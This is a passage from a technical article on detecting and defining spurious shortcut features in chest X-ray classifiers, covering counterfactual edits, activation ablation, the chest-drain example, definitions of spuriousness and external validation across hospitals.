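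The values in the last column should be compared with a baseline. The classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data had average effects close to zero, but the average absolute change in its scores was 0.12. Much of that change is probably a side effect of the editing, so a developer who looked only at this column could conclude that the classifier relied on pacemakers when it did so little or not at all.

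### How far to trust generated edits

In newer work, researchers check the edits more carefully. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, begin with a null edit, in which the generative model reproduces an X-ray without changing any of its attributes. Any difference from the original is an error.

They then planted ten levels of correlation between fluid around the lungs and the view, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Editing the view changed 11% of predictions with no planted correlation and 47% at the strongest level. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it would not have revealed the problem.

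The 11% may partly reflect edits that changed more than the view. The team checked its edits with separate classifiers, and the fluid classifier's output matched the original label in only 72.6% of the view-edited images. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes, but in others the edit may have added or removed fluid. Small objects are also difficult to edit. When the team tried to add or remove a medical device in an X-ray, the result matched the request 72.9% of the time.

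In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated edits predict how a classifier's performance changes on real images. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner, then measured the change in performance on X-rays edited to look as if they came from another make and on real X-rays from that make. Across 18 classifiers, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening the image, the best of the simpler alterations they tried. The correlation was 0.85 when they edited the patient's recorded sex. It was 0.69 for mammography scanners, where the edits usually predicted the direction of the change but underestimated its size.

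It can also be hard to change one concept alone, such as a patient's sex in an image. Stammel and colleagues warn that such an edit may alter anatomy, imaging conditions or shortcuts that correlate with sex. A large effect would mean that the classifier responds to something the edit changed, but would not identify what.

A radiologist inspecting the edited images catches only some of these problems. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes edits that left most clinicians' diagnoses unchanged but substantially altered the classifiers' predictions.

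The attackers in that work deliberately searched for such changes, so ordinary edits should cause them less often. But an image can look right to a doctor and still contain an artefact that affects a classifier.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the related concern that a generated image may reflect what the generative model has learned about X-rays more than how the classifier makes its decisions. It proposes editing chosen regions of the original image without a generative model. Generative editors are still improving, however. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) reports a joint validity of 93.5% over 2,400 editing requests, though only on X-rays from one source.

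### Changing an internal activation

A developer can also change the network's internal representation of an image instead of the image itself. The developer runs the image through the network up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation that represents the concept with zero, an average value or the value from another image, and then runs the remaining layers. The SHIFT experiment on biographies was a test of this kind until the researchers retrained the classifier.

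The test assumes that the chosen unit represents the concept and that the later layers can process the altered activations normally. Setting a unit to zero can produce a combination of activations that no real image would produce, and the output may change for that reason alone. The ROAR paper raises the same objection to blanking pixels.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used controls that address this problem when testing eight sparse-autoencoder features in a network that identifies aircraft. Sharma set each feature to zero and compared the result with setting a random feature to zero. Sharma also passed the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature, because the autoencoder's own errors can affect the output. In another test, Sharma blurred the part of the photograph that activated the feature most and compared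 the result with blurring a random part. Blurring avoids the sharp edges that a solid block of colour would add.

Controls like these help to interpret a change in the output, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because the developer may have switched off the wrong unit. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a small artificial network whose true features were known. Bal matched each of 22 features to the autoencoder unit whose direction was most similar. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched units never became active when their feature was present, so switching them off did nothing, compared with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained autoencoder.

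Some of the inactive units could still change the output when Bal artificially increased their activity. The later layers could therefore respond to these units, even though the units were inactive on ordinary inputs containing the feature. Switching a unit off and increasing its activity can lead to opposite conclusions, and only switching it off measures the unit's contribution to the network's normal output.

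### An attention head drawn to corner text

X-rays often have text in a corner, such as a hospital code, and a classifier could use it to predict where the patient was treated. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the part of a network that responds to this text. In a vision transformer, attention heads combine information from the patches of an image, weighting some more than others. One of the 144 heads in the network they studied often gave far more weight to the top-left corner than to the lungs.

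They used different models at different stages of the study:

| Stage | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the head | General-purpose network trained on everyday photographs | The head favoured the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays (62%) |
| Painting over the corner text | The same network | The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 images and 0.99 in the other 77 |
| Switching off the head | A classifier fine-tuned on chest X-rays | Predictions changed for 4.9% of the 123 images and 5.2% of the 77 (p = 0.340) |
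| Switching off three heads | The same fine-tuned classifier | Predictions changed for 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.532) |

The p-values come from comparing images in which the head favoured the corner with images in which it did not. Neither test showed a significant difference. Switching off the single head in another fine-tuned classifier gave a similar result (p = 0.435).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, so other components make up for the missing heads. They argue that the signal must be real because painting over the text changed the head's attention. They also argue that the ablation must have worked because switching off three heads changed twice as many predictions as switching off one.

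A simpler reading is that the classifiers' predictions do not depend on the text. The painting experiment measured attention in the general-purpose network, which had never learned to diagnose X-rays. It shows that the head responds to something in the corner, which may be contrast more than text, because the head's attention to the corner increased when the researchers covered the text with a plain grey square. A fine-tuned classifier could retain such a head without using its output to make predictions.

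The ablation of three heads adds little support for redundancy. The researchers chose the two additional heads because their attention was concentrated on few patches. They did not show that these heads favoured corner text, so switching them off cannot be assumed to remove two more copies of the signal. The extra changes in prediction were also at least as common in images where the original head had ignored the corner, as one would expect from general damage to the network.

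In a separate experiment, Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned the whole network on 200 X-rays, and the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the original 123 images. This is evidence that the behaviour survives fine-tuning, but again not that it influences a diagnosis.

The null results cannot prove that the text has no effect, either. When the researchers switched off the single head, about six predictions changed in one group and four in the other, so the comparison could easily have missed a small difference.

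Muhumuza and Kalenzi could separate the two readings by running a fine-tuned classifier on the X-rays before and after painting over the text, and comparing the change in its predictions with the change after painting over an equally large area elsewhere. If the classifier uses the text but stores that signal redundantly, erasing the text should change its predictions, because it removes the source of every copy. If the classifier does not use the text, its predictions should barely change. This is a behavioural test, and they had already made the edited images it requires, although they write that behavioural testing cannot find the problem.

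If the predictions did change, the classifier would be relying on the text, but the test could not determine whether this was a mistake. An average effect of 0.30 means that the classifier's score rises by 0.30 on average when the feature is present, whether that feature is a hospital code or the edge of a collapsed lung. Whether the classifier should use the feature depends on the task and on where the hospital intends to use the classifier.

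## Why the same concept can be causal, useful or spurious

It may be appropriate for a classifier to respond to chest drains in one ward but not in another, even with the same weights. "Spurious" describes a relation between a concept, a label, a group of patients and a purpose, and changing any of the four can change whether the term applies. Part of that relation is causal, so this section begins with the ways a concept can be connected to a disease.

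### Four causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Four small graphs cover most of the concepts a person might name in a chest X-ray:

- Cause of the disease: broken rib → collapsed lung
- Effect of the disease: collapsed lung → visible lung edge
- Effect of treatment: collapsed lung → decision to treat → chest drain
- Trace of where the image was taken: corner marker ← hospital → share of patients with a collapsed lung

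In the last graph, neither the marker nor the disease affects the other. They are associated because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a pneumonia classifier that learned such a marker. It detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital.

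A visible lung edge on an X-ray is an effect of the disease, and radiologists look for it because diagnosis means reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Castro and colleagues call this kind of prediction "anticausal". The sign is reliable because it depends on how air and lung tissue absorb X-rays, which is the same in every hospital. An expert who removed every concept that does not cause the disease would therefore remove the best evidence for it.

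The drain is also an effect of the disease, but it is present only after someone has noticed the collapsed lung and decided to insert it. How strongly drains and collapsed lungs are correlated therefore depends on when the hospital takes the X-ray and how its doctors treat the condition.

The graph should also include the label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, but it could change a dermatologist's judgement that the mole is "suspicious". Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have known the results of other tests. A radiologist who sees a drain has a reason to look for a collapsed lung and mention it in the report. In a dataset labelled from reports, the drain can therefore be both an effect of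 the disease and a cause of the label.

### The chest drain in three tasks

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, counted the drains in 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Drains appeared in 581 of the 760 images with a pneumothorax (76%) and in 293 of the 2,302 without one (13%). Of the patients with a drain, 66% had a pneumothorax, compared with 8% of those without. Because the team had selected the images so that about a quarter showed the disease, the 66% and 8% would both be lower in everyday practice. The association is real, but whether a classifier should use it depends on the task.

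The first task is to find untreated cases quickly. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) wanted to move urgent images to the front of the radiologists' queue in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*. In Munich, a report on an X-ray with a pneumothorax took an hour and a half on average, although an experienced radiologist can read the image in a minute or two. The patients who would gain most have no drain yet, so a classifier that relies on drains would move the wrong patients to the front. Removing the drain concept should help here, if the classifier can recognise the disease from the lung.

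Even in this task, whether the drain is a spurious concept depends on the label. If the label is "pneumothorax", the drain should not affect the score. If the label is "untreated pneumothorax", a drain is good evidence against it, and a classifier without access to the drain could not tell a treated patient from an untreated one whose lung looks the same.

Rueckel and colleagues tried to reduce the drain's influence without removing it. They trained an algorithm on images in which people had outlined the collapsed area, so that it would learn to use that area. An earlier version, with outlines for about half of the positive cases, had an AUC of 0.767 for one-sided collapses with a drain and 0.601 for those without. A later version, with outlines for every positive case, had AUCs of 0.892 and 0.831, so the gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. The later version's training images also came from more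 hospitals, which may explain part of the improvement.

The second task is an audit of which patients received treatment. In this task, the drain is nearly the thing being predicted, and its association with the label should hold wherever doctors use drains. Removing it would ruin the classifier. The audit would still need other evidence, because doctors may also observe a patient or operate.

In the third task, doctors in intensive care want to know whether a patient's lung has re-expanded or collapsed again. A drain suggests that the patient recently had a problem, so the risk of a collapsed lung may well be above average. The size of the increase depends on how soon the unit takes drains out and how often it inserts them for other reasons, such as removing fluid. Removing the drain concept from the classifier could discard useful information, but a classifier that applied the risk from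 its training data could be badly wrong.

Kina and Petersen, who rescaled a network's scores separately for images with and without drains, treat this last problem as one of calibration, meaning the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual rates. If a group's disease rate is π in the training data and π* where the hospital uses the classifier, a score r should become:

r′ = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

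Suppose 75% of patients with drains had a collapsed lung in the training data, but only 30% do in the intensive care unit. A score of 0.90 for a patient with a drain should fall to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.28) = 0.56. Kina and Petersen used the same rate for patients with and without drains, but a unit that knew its own rates could use a different one for each group and so keep any diagnostic information the drain provides. This works only if healthy and collapsed lungs within each group look as they did in training, and someone must record which patients have drains.

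An accurate score can be of little use if it repeats what the doctor already knows. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated each patient's risk from discharge summaries written before the current hospital stay. They paired every X-ray that showed a disease with an X-ray that did not, taken from a patient with nearly the same estimated risk. The classifiers did substantially worse on these pairs than on the full test set.

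The team also kept all the patients but gave each the weight P(label)/P(label | earlier notes). If 10% of patients have a disease, a diseased patient whose notes suggested a 40% risk counts a quarter as much as usual. This weighting makes the label independent of the notes, and performance fell again, though by less. The classifiers may have been inferring the patient's history from the image, but high-risk patients without the disease may also be harder to tell from those with it. In intensive care, a classifier that mostly detected drains could score well without giving doctors any new information, because they can already see the drain.

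### Age and sex as risk factors

The same question applies to age and sex, but these are often genuine risk factors. According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a patient's characteristics can be linked to the disease itself, to how it looks in an image, or to how people label it. The first two links may help with diagnosis, but with the third, a classifier may learn to copy the labellers' mistakes.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) points out that breast cancer is more common in women, so hiding a patient's sex could make a classifier less accurate. But relying too heavily on sex could make the classifier miss cancers in men. The paper proposes calling a characteristic such as sex a shortcut only when its effect on the model reduces fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement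 is considerable.

To apply this definition, they trained 125 versions of a classifier for fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly its internal features encoded age. Versions that encoded age less strongly tended to be slightly fairer across ages, but also less accurate. After they altered the training data so that patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than the others, the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness rose from 0.22 to 0.67.

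A skin classifier gave a different result. In its data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it. The classifier encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older people. Even so, varying the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. Each version was a newly trained model, so these results do not measure any one model's reliance on age.

### Definitions of "spurious", tested on the drain

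Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. Some define it as a feature with no causal link to the label, and others as one that fails when the data change. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both ideas, describing spurious correlations as ones that do not imply causation and tend to change with the data.

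The two ideas can classify the same concept differently. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both and neither causes the other, yet the association is stable enough to predict one from the other. The drain is the opposite case, because the disease leads to the drain but the association can disappear when the classifier moves to another ward. A causal definition also doesn't separate the drain, a sign of treatment, from the visible lung edge, a sign of disease. If a causal link in either direction is enough, neither is spurious, and if only causes of the disease are acceptable, both are.

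**Instability** is a better criterion for spuriousness. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) defines spurious correlations as ones that do not hold under "natural distribution shifts", meaning differences that arise in passively collected data. By this definition, the drain is spurious if the classifier moves from intensive care to an emergency department where patients have just arrived, but it may not be if the classifier moves between two intensive care units with the same practices. Testing at another hospital therefore shows only whether the correlation is stable across the hospitals compared. Bell and Wang add that no correlation would survive every conceivable change, so someone has to choose which changes matter.

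**Counterfactual invariance** is a requirement on the model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model f counterfactually invariant to a concept Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. The definition assumes that someone has already decided that Z should not matter. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement" for the analyst.

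For the drain, "all else had stayed the same" can mean two things. If Z is the tube in the picture, X(z) is the same chest with the tube erased, and a pneumothorax classifier should give both images the same score. If Z is the treatment, X(z) shows the patient as they would have looked without it, probably with a more collapsed lung. A model invariant to treatment could not use the size of the collapse, because treatment changes it. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model ignores anything in the input that depends on both Z and the label, even if it would be useful everywhere.

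They also found that two datasets with equally strong correlations can need different repairs. They compared two tasks, giving a product review's sentiment the same strength of association with the label in both. In one, a model predicted from the review's text whether readers would find it helpful, so the text influenced the label. In the other, it predicted whether the product was clothing, so the label influenced the text.

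If a model ignores sentiment, the theory predicts that its scores will have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews in the first task, but only among reviews with the same label in the second. Penalising departures from the right pattern during training made the models less sensitive to adjective swaps, such as replacing a negative adjective with a positive one. In the clothing task, a penalty based on the wrong pattern made the model more sensitive to these swaps.

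Applied to the drain, the second pattern means that patients with a collapsed lung should get similar scores with and without a drain. A model that looked only at the lung could fail this check if doctors drain large collapses more often than small ones. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard too much when the concept and the legitimate evidence have a common cause. This may not matter much in the Munich data, where drains were about equally common in small, medium and large one-sided collapses (75%, 78% and 72%).

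**Necessity and sufficiency** distinguish between kinds of spurious feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities:

- Necessity: among cases with the feature and the label, the probability that changing the feature would change the label.
- Sufficiency: among cases with neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

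One definition of a feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for the reviewer's opinion, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should use it but not base its prediction on that word alone.

For the label "pneumothorax", the drain's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both close to zero, since drawing or erasing a tube on the image does not change the diagnosis. For the label "has a drain", both are 1. Intensive care doctors might also want an alert for "has a drain, but the lung is still collapsed". For this label, the drain's necessity is 1, but adding a drain produces the label only if the lung is collapsed, which was true of 8% of the Munich patients without drains. The drain then plays the same role as "not", and removing the concept would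 make the alert impossible.

The definitions suit text better than X-rays, because the words of a review largely determine its label. If an X-ray's label is the patient's true condition, erasing the visible lung edge from the image does not change the label either, so the edge also scores zero, even though it is the best sign of the disease. It scores higher if the label is a radiologist's reading of the image.

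Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly harmed its performance. They also found it hard to isolate and measure a model's dependence on such a feature. For example, one language model had to judge whether a sentence followed from another that shared most of its words. When the correct answer was no, the model was right 56.2% of the time on one test set and 93.6% on another. The first set also required understanding grammar that was rare in training, so the model's low score there could not be attributed to word overlap alone.

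**Bell and Wang's pragmatic account** describes how researchers use the word "spurious". They reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) defined spuriousness in causal terms. The others judged correlations by whether they generalise to new data (44%), are relevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or are what a human would use (18%). Some papers used more than one criterion.

The drain is spurious by some criteria but not by others. When the task is to find untreated patients, the drain is irrelevant and relying on it could cause harm. Yet a radiologist who sees a drain will reasonably suspect a pneumothorax, so a classifier that uses it is doing something people also do. Whether it generalises depends on the wards. Two teams could therefore agree on every fact about the drain and still disagree about whether it is spurious. The pragmatic account explains this disagreement, but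 the teams can work out who is right only by agreeing on what the classifier is for.

### Informative features that do not matter, and the reverse

Measuring which concepts predict the label cannot replace these judgements, as Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a simple model of restaurant reviews. Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive 80% of the time, so the word is informative about the label. But the label is invariant to the word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change the writer's opinion.

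A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose four phrases are equally common in reviews: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. Half the reviews with "wasn't" are positive, as are half of those without it, so the word on its own doesn't help predict the label. Yet swapping "was" and "wasn't" reverses the meaning of every phrase.

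The same could be true of the drain in an audit of whether patients had the right treatment. In a simplified version, a case passes if the patient has both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, the drain alone does not predict the result, but the audit still requires knowing whether the patient has one. So balancing a dataset until a concept no longer predicts the label does not make the concept irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

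### When removing a spurious feature does harm

Removing a feature can make a model worse even when everyone agrees that the feature is spurious. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for a setting that seems to favour removal. The label is an exact linear function of some core features z. The spurious feature s is also a linear function of z, so it adds no information. But there are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The learning algorithm uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, much as training large networks tends to produce simple solutions.

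In their example, the true label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. There is one training example, z = (1, 0, 0), for which s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the learner gives z₁ a weight of 2 and ignores z₂ and z₃, which were both zero in training. With s, it can fit the example more cheaply by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then

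z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

Using the spurious feature s amounts to a guess about z₂ and z₃, the two features that did not vary in the training data. The guess is exactly right for z₂ and badly wrong for z₃, so removing s makes predictions worse for groups that differ mainly in z₂ and better for groups that differ mainly in z₃.

The general result has the same form. Let u be the part of the true weights that the training data leave undetermined, v the corresponding part of the weights that define s, and w the weight the learner gives to s. Without s, the average squared error is the mean of (u·z)². With s, it is the mean of (u·z − w v·z)². Removing s therefore increases the error when w v·z is, on average, a better estimate of u·z than zero is, which depends on the z values of the people the model will be used for. Khani and Liang prove that knowing how s and y are related is not enough to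 determine whether removal increases the error, and that it can do so even if s and y are independent in both the training and the test data.

They then trained a small neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The network also received a separate yes-or-no input for earrings, the spurious feature. The table gives the accuracy with and without this input, averaged over 50 runs.

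| Group | Share of people | With earring entry | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. If the four groups were the same size, removal would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. Whether it helps or harms overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of groups in the population. The harm may also shrink with more data. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the gap between the two models narrowed as the training set grew.

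Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy without restoring the earring entry. They used the first model to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the entry on those labels as well. Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, and its accuracy for people with only earrings was 58.7%. Deleting a concept from the inputs can even leave a model's behaviour unchanged. They prove that, in the linear setting, a model trained this way makes exactly the same predictions as the one that uses s, because it can compute s from the core features.

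### Risk factors that nobody has listed

An expert can also remove something valuable by mistake. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, divide what a model might use into known medical concepts (C), unknown but legitimate ones (U), and shortcuts (S). Their example of U is a "saber-sheath trachea", an unusually narrow windpipe. An earlier model had found it relevant to recognising a flare-up of COPD, a chronic lung disease. Most doctors asked what such a model should use would mention over-inflated lungs but not the windpipe.

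A model restricted to the doctors' list would lose this sign. A model free to use everything might learn a shortcut instead. Suppose the true label is Y = C + U, and S happens to equal C throughout the training data. Every prediction of the form

(1 − t)C + U + tS

then fits perfectly, whatever the value of t. The solution with the smallest weights has t = 0.5, so it relies on the shortcut for half of what C should contribute, and it will fail when S and C separate.

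One remedy is to fit the known concepts first, then fit a second model only to the remaining error. This works if U is unrelated to the shortcut. But suppose U tends to rise by 0.5 when C rises by 1. The first model learns 1.5C, leaving an error of U − 0.5C. Because S equals C in training, the second model can fit this error as U − 0.5S and so rely on the shortcut again.

The team's second remedy is a penalty that is small for known concepts and large for anything else, so that the model adds a feature only if it improves the prediction. This allows U to be correlated with S, but it assumes that the shortcut adds nothing to the prediction once C is given, and that the shortcut does not affect C. The team acknowledges that no one can test these assumptions without knowing what the shortcut is. A chest drain could easily violate the first assumption, since it may indicate a pneumothorax too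 small to see.

An expert reviewing a list of concepts faces the same difficulty. A narrow windpipe and a scanner artefact may both be unfamiliar to the expert, and both may predict the label. If the expert deletes them and the score falls, the expert still cannot tell which was a real sign of disease.

### Identical data from different causes

Suppose that at two hospitals, a narrow windpipe appears in the images of 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it. At the first hospital, the disease narrows the windpipe. At the second, the disease doesn't affect the windpipe, but most patients who have it are on a ward whose scanner makes windpipes look narrow. If the images and labels are otherwise alike, the two datasets are statistically identical, so removing the windpipe from the images and retraining the model would give the same expected score at both hospitals. But on a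 new ward, a narrow windpipe would help predict the disease only at the first hospital.

Conversely, retrained models can behave differently even when the causal graph stays the same. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained networks of various sizes on artificial data from a single causal graph. Larger networks relied less on the spurious cue when the intended cue was complicated but sufficient to determine the label. They relied on it more when the intended cue could not fully determine the label, especially if few training examples broke the spurious correlation.

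Retraining therefore can't establish whether a concept is spurious, because that depends on how the data were generated. Deciding this for the two hospitals would require other information, such as records of which scanner each ward used or images of the same patients from both scanners.

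## What external datasets reveal, and which shortcuts survive them

Data from another hospital can supply some of this missing information. A collapsed lung looks much the same on an X-ray in any hospital, but how often such patients already have a drain depends on local practice. If a classifier relies on drains, its score should fall at a hospital where drains and collapsed lungs seldom occur together. Unlike retraining, this test leaves the weights fixed, but the two hospitals will also differ in many ways that the test doesn't control for.

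### The drain and the lung sign at a second hospital

In the earlier example, three models each scored 90%. One used only the drain D, one used only the lung sign L, and the third used both and guessed when they disagreed.

Suppose that at a second hospital L still matches the diagnosis in 90% of patients, but D matches it in a share q. The D-only model then scores q and the L-only model scores 90%. For the model that uses both, the signs are both right in 0.9q of patients, and it wins half of the disagreements:

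accuracy = 0.9q + [0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q]/2 = (0.9 + q)/2

| Drain matches the diagnosis in | D only | L only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of patients | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% of patients | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 10% of patients | 10% | 90% | 50% |

At 50%, the drain carries no information about the diagnosis, so the scores are the same as when the developers shuffled D at the first hospital. At 10%, the drain is misleading, which could happen on a ward where new patients arrive untreated and recovering patients keep their drains until after the lung has re-expanded. At 90%, all three models pass and the shortcut goes unnoticed.

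An external dataset can therefore expose the drain shortcut only if drains and the diagnosis are related differently there than in the training data. Developers can check this before running the classifier by counting drains among patients with and without the disease.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The X-rays labelled as pneumonia made up 1.2% of the NIH set, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai set and 1.0% of the Indiana set. The team trained neural networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

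| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but did no better than the single-source networks within either hospital. AUC measures how often a random pneumonia case is ranked above a random case without pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank most pairs correctly, which raises the pooled score. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

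This network also had the largest fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, yet its score in Indiana was the highest of the three. A large fall can thus reflect an inflated internal score more than a poor external one. The Indiana scores are imprecise, however, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source, so covering the metal markers in the corners would not have hidden the source. This shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks used it.

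To test this more directly, the team assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
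| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the pooled test set and worse in Indiana as the hospital became more predictive of the disease. Because the team chose the prevalences, differences between the hospitals' scanners or patients cannot by themselves explain this pattern. The rise in the pooled score is well beyond chance, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

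### COVID-19 classifiers at new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any feature that identified an X-ray's source also predicted its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation with two datasets in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The first combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with negative ones from the NIH. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with negative X-rays from one hospital and positive ones from several.

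Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second, which came from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on X-rays from their own dataset and badly on those from the other, although the team had expected X-rays from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues then considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. Differences in labelling could also have explained it, because X-rays in scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

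Editing the images without changing the networks greatly strengthened the evidence that the networks relied on shortcuts. In one example, swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

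*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later evaluated published models on data from several hospitals. Its results confirmed that the early scores were too high and contradicted many original reports of AUCs above 0.90.

Shortcuts can also lie in properties of the whole image, such as contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software. To detect these differences, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, took 46,894 X-rays labelled as normal, changed the contrast or sharpness of a random half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed a disease, these "detectives" could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness.

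The team then ran the detectives on COVID-19 datasets. If a detective's score separates positive from negative X-rays, the two groups must differ in sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, a public collection merged from many sources, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections assembled by medical institutions, AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. The team trained one classifier on COVIDx and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, and tested both on those three collections.

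| Trained on | Internal | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (several institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared only the internal scores would have chosen the wrong classifier. The detectives examine datasets, not classifiers, so they show only that the COVIDx classifier could have used contrast and sharpness. It may also have used other differences between the sources.

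### Shortcuts that hold at both hospitals

The Henry Ford classifier's steady scores are encouraging, but they do not prove that it relies on signs of COVID-19 in the lungs. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also score as well at a second hospital if the shortcut is associated with COVID-19 there too.

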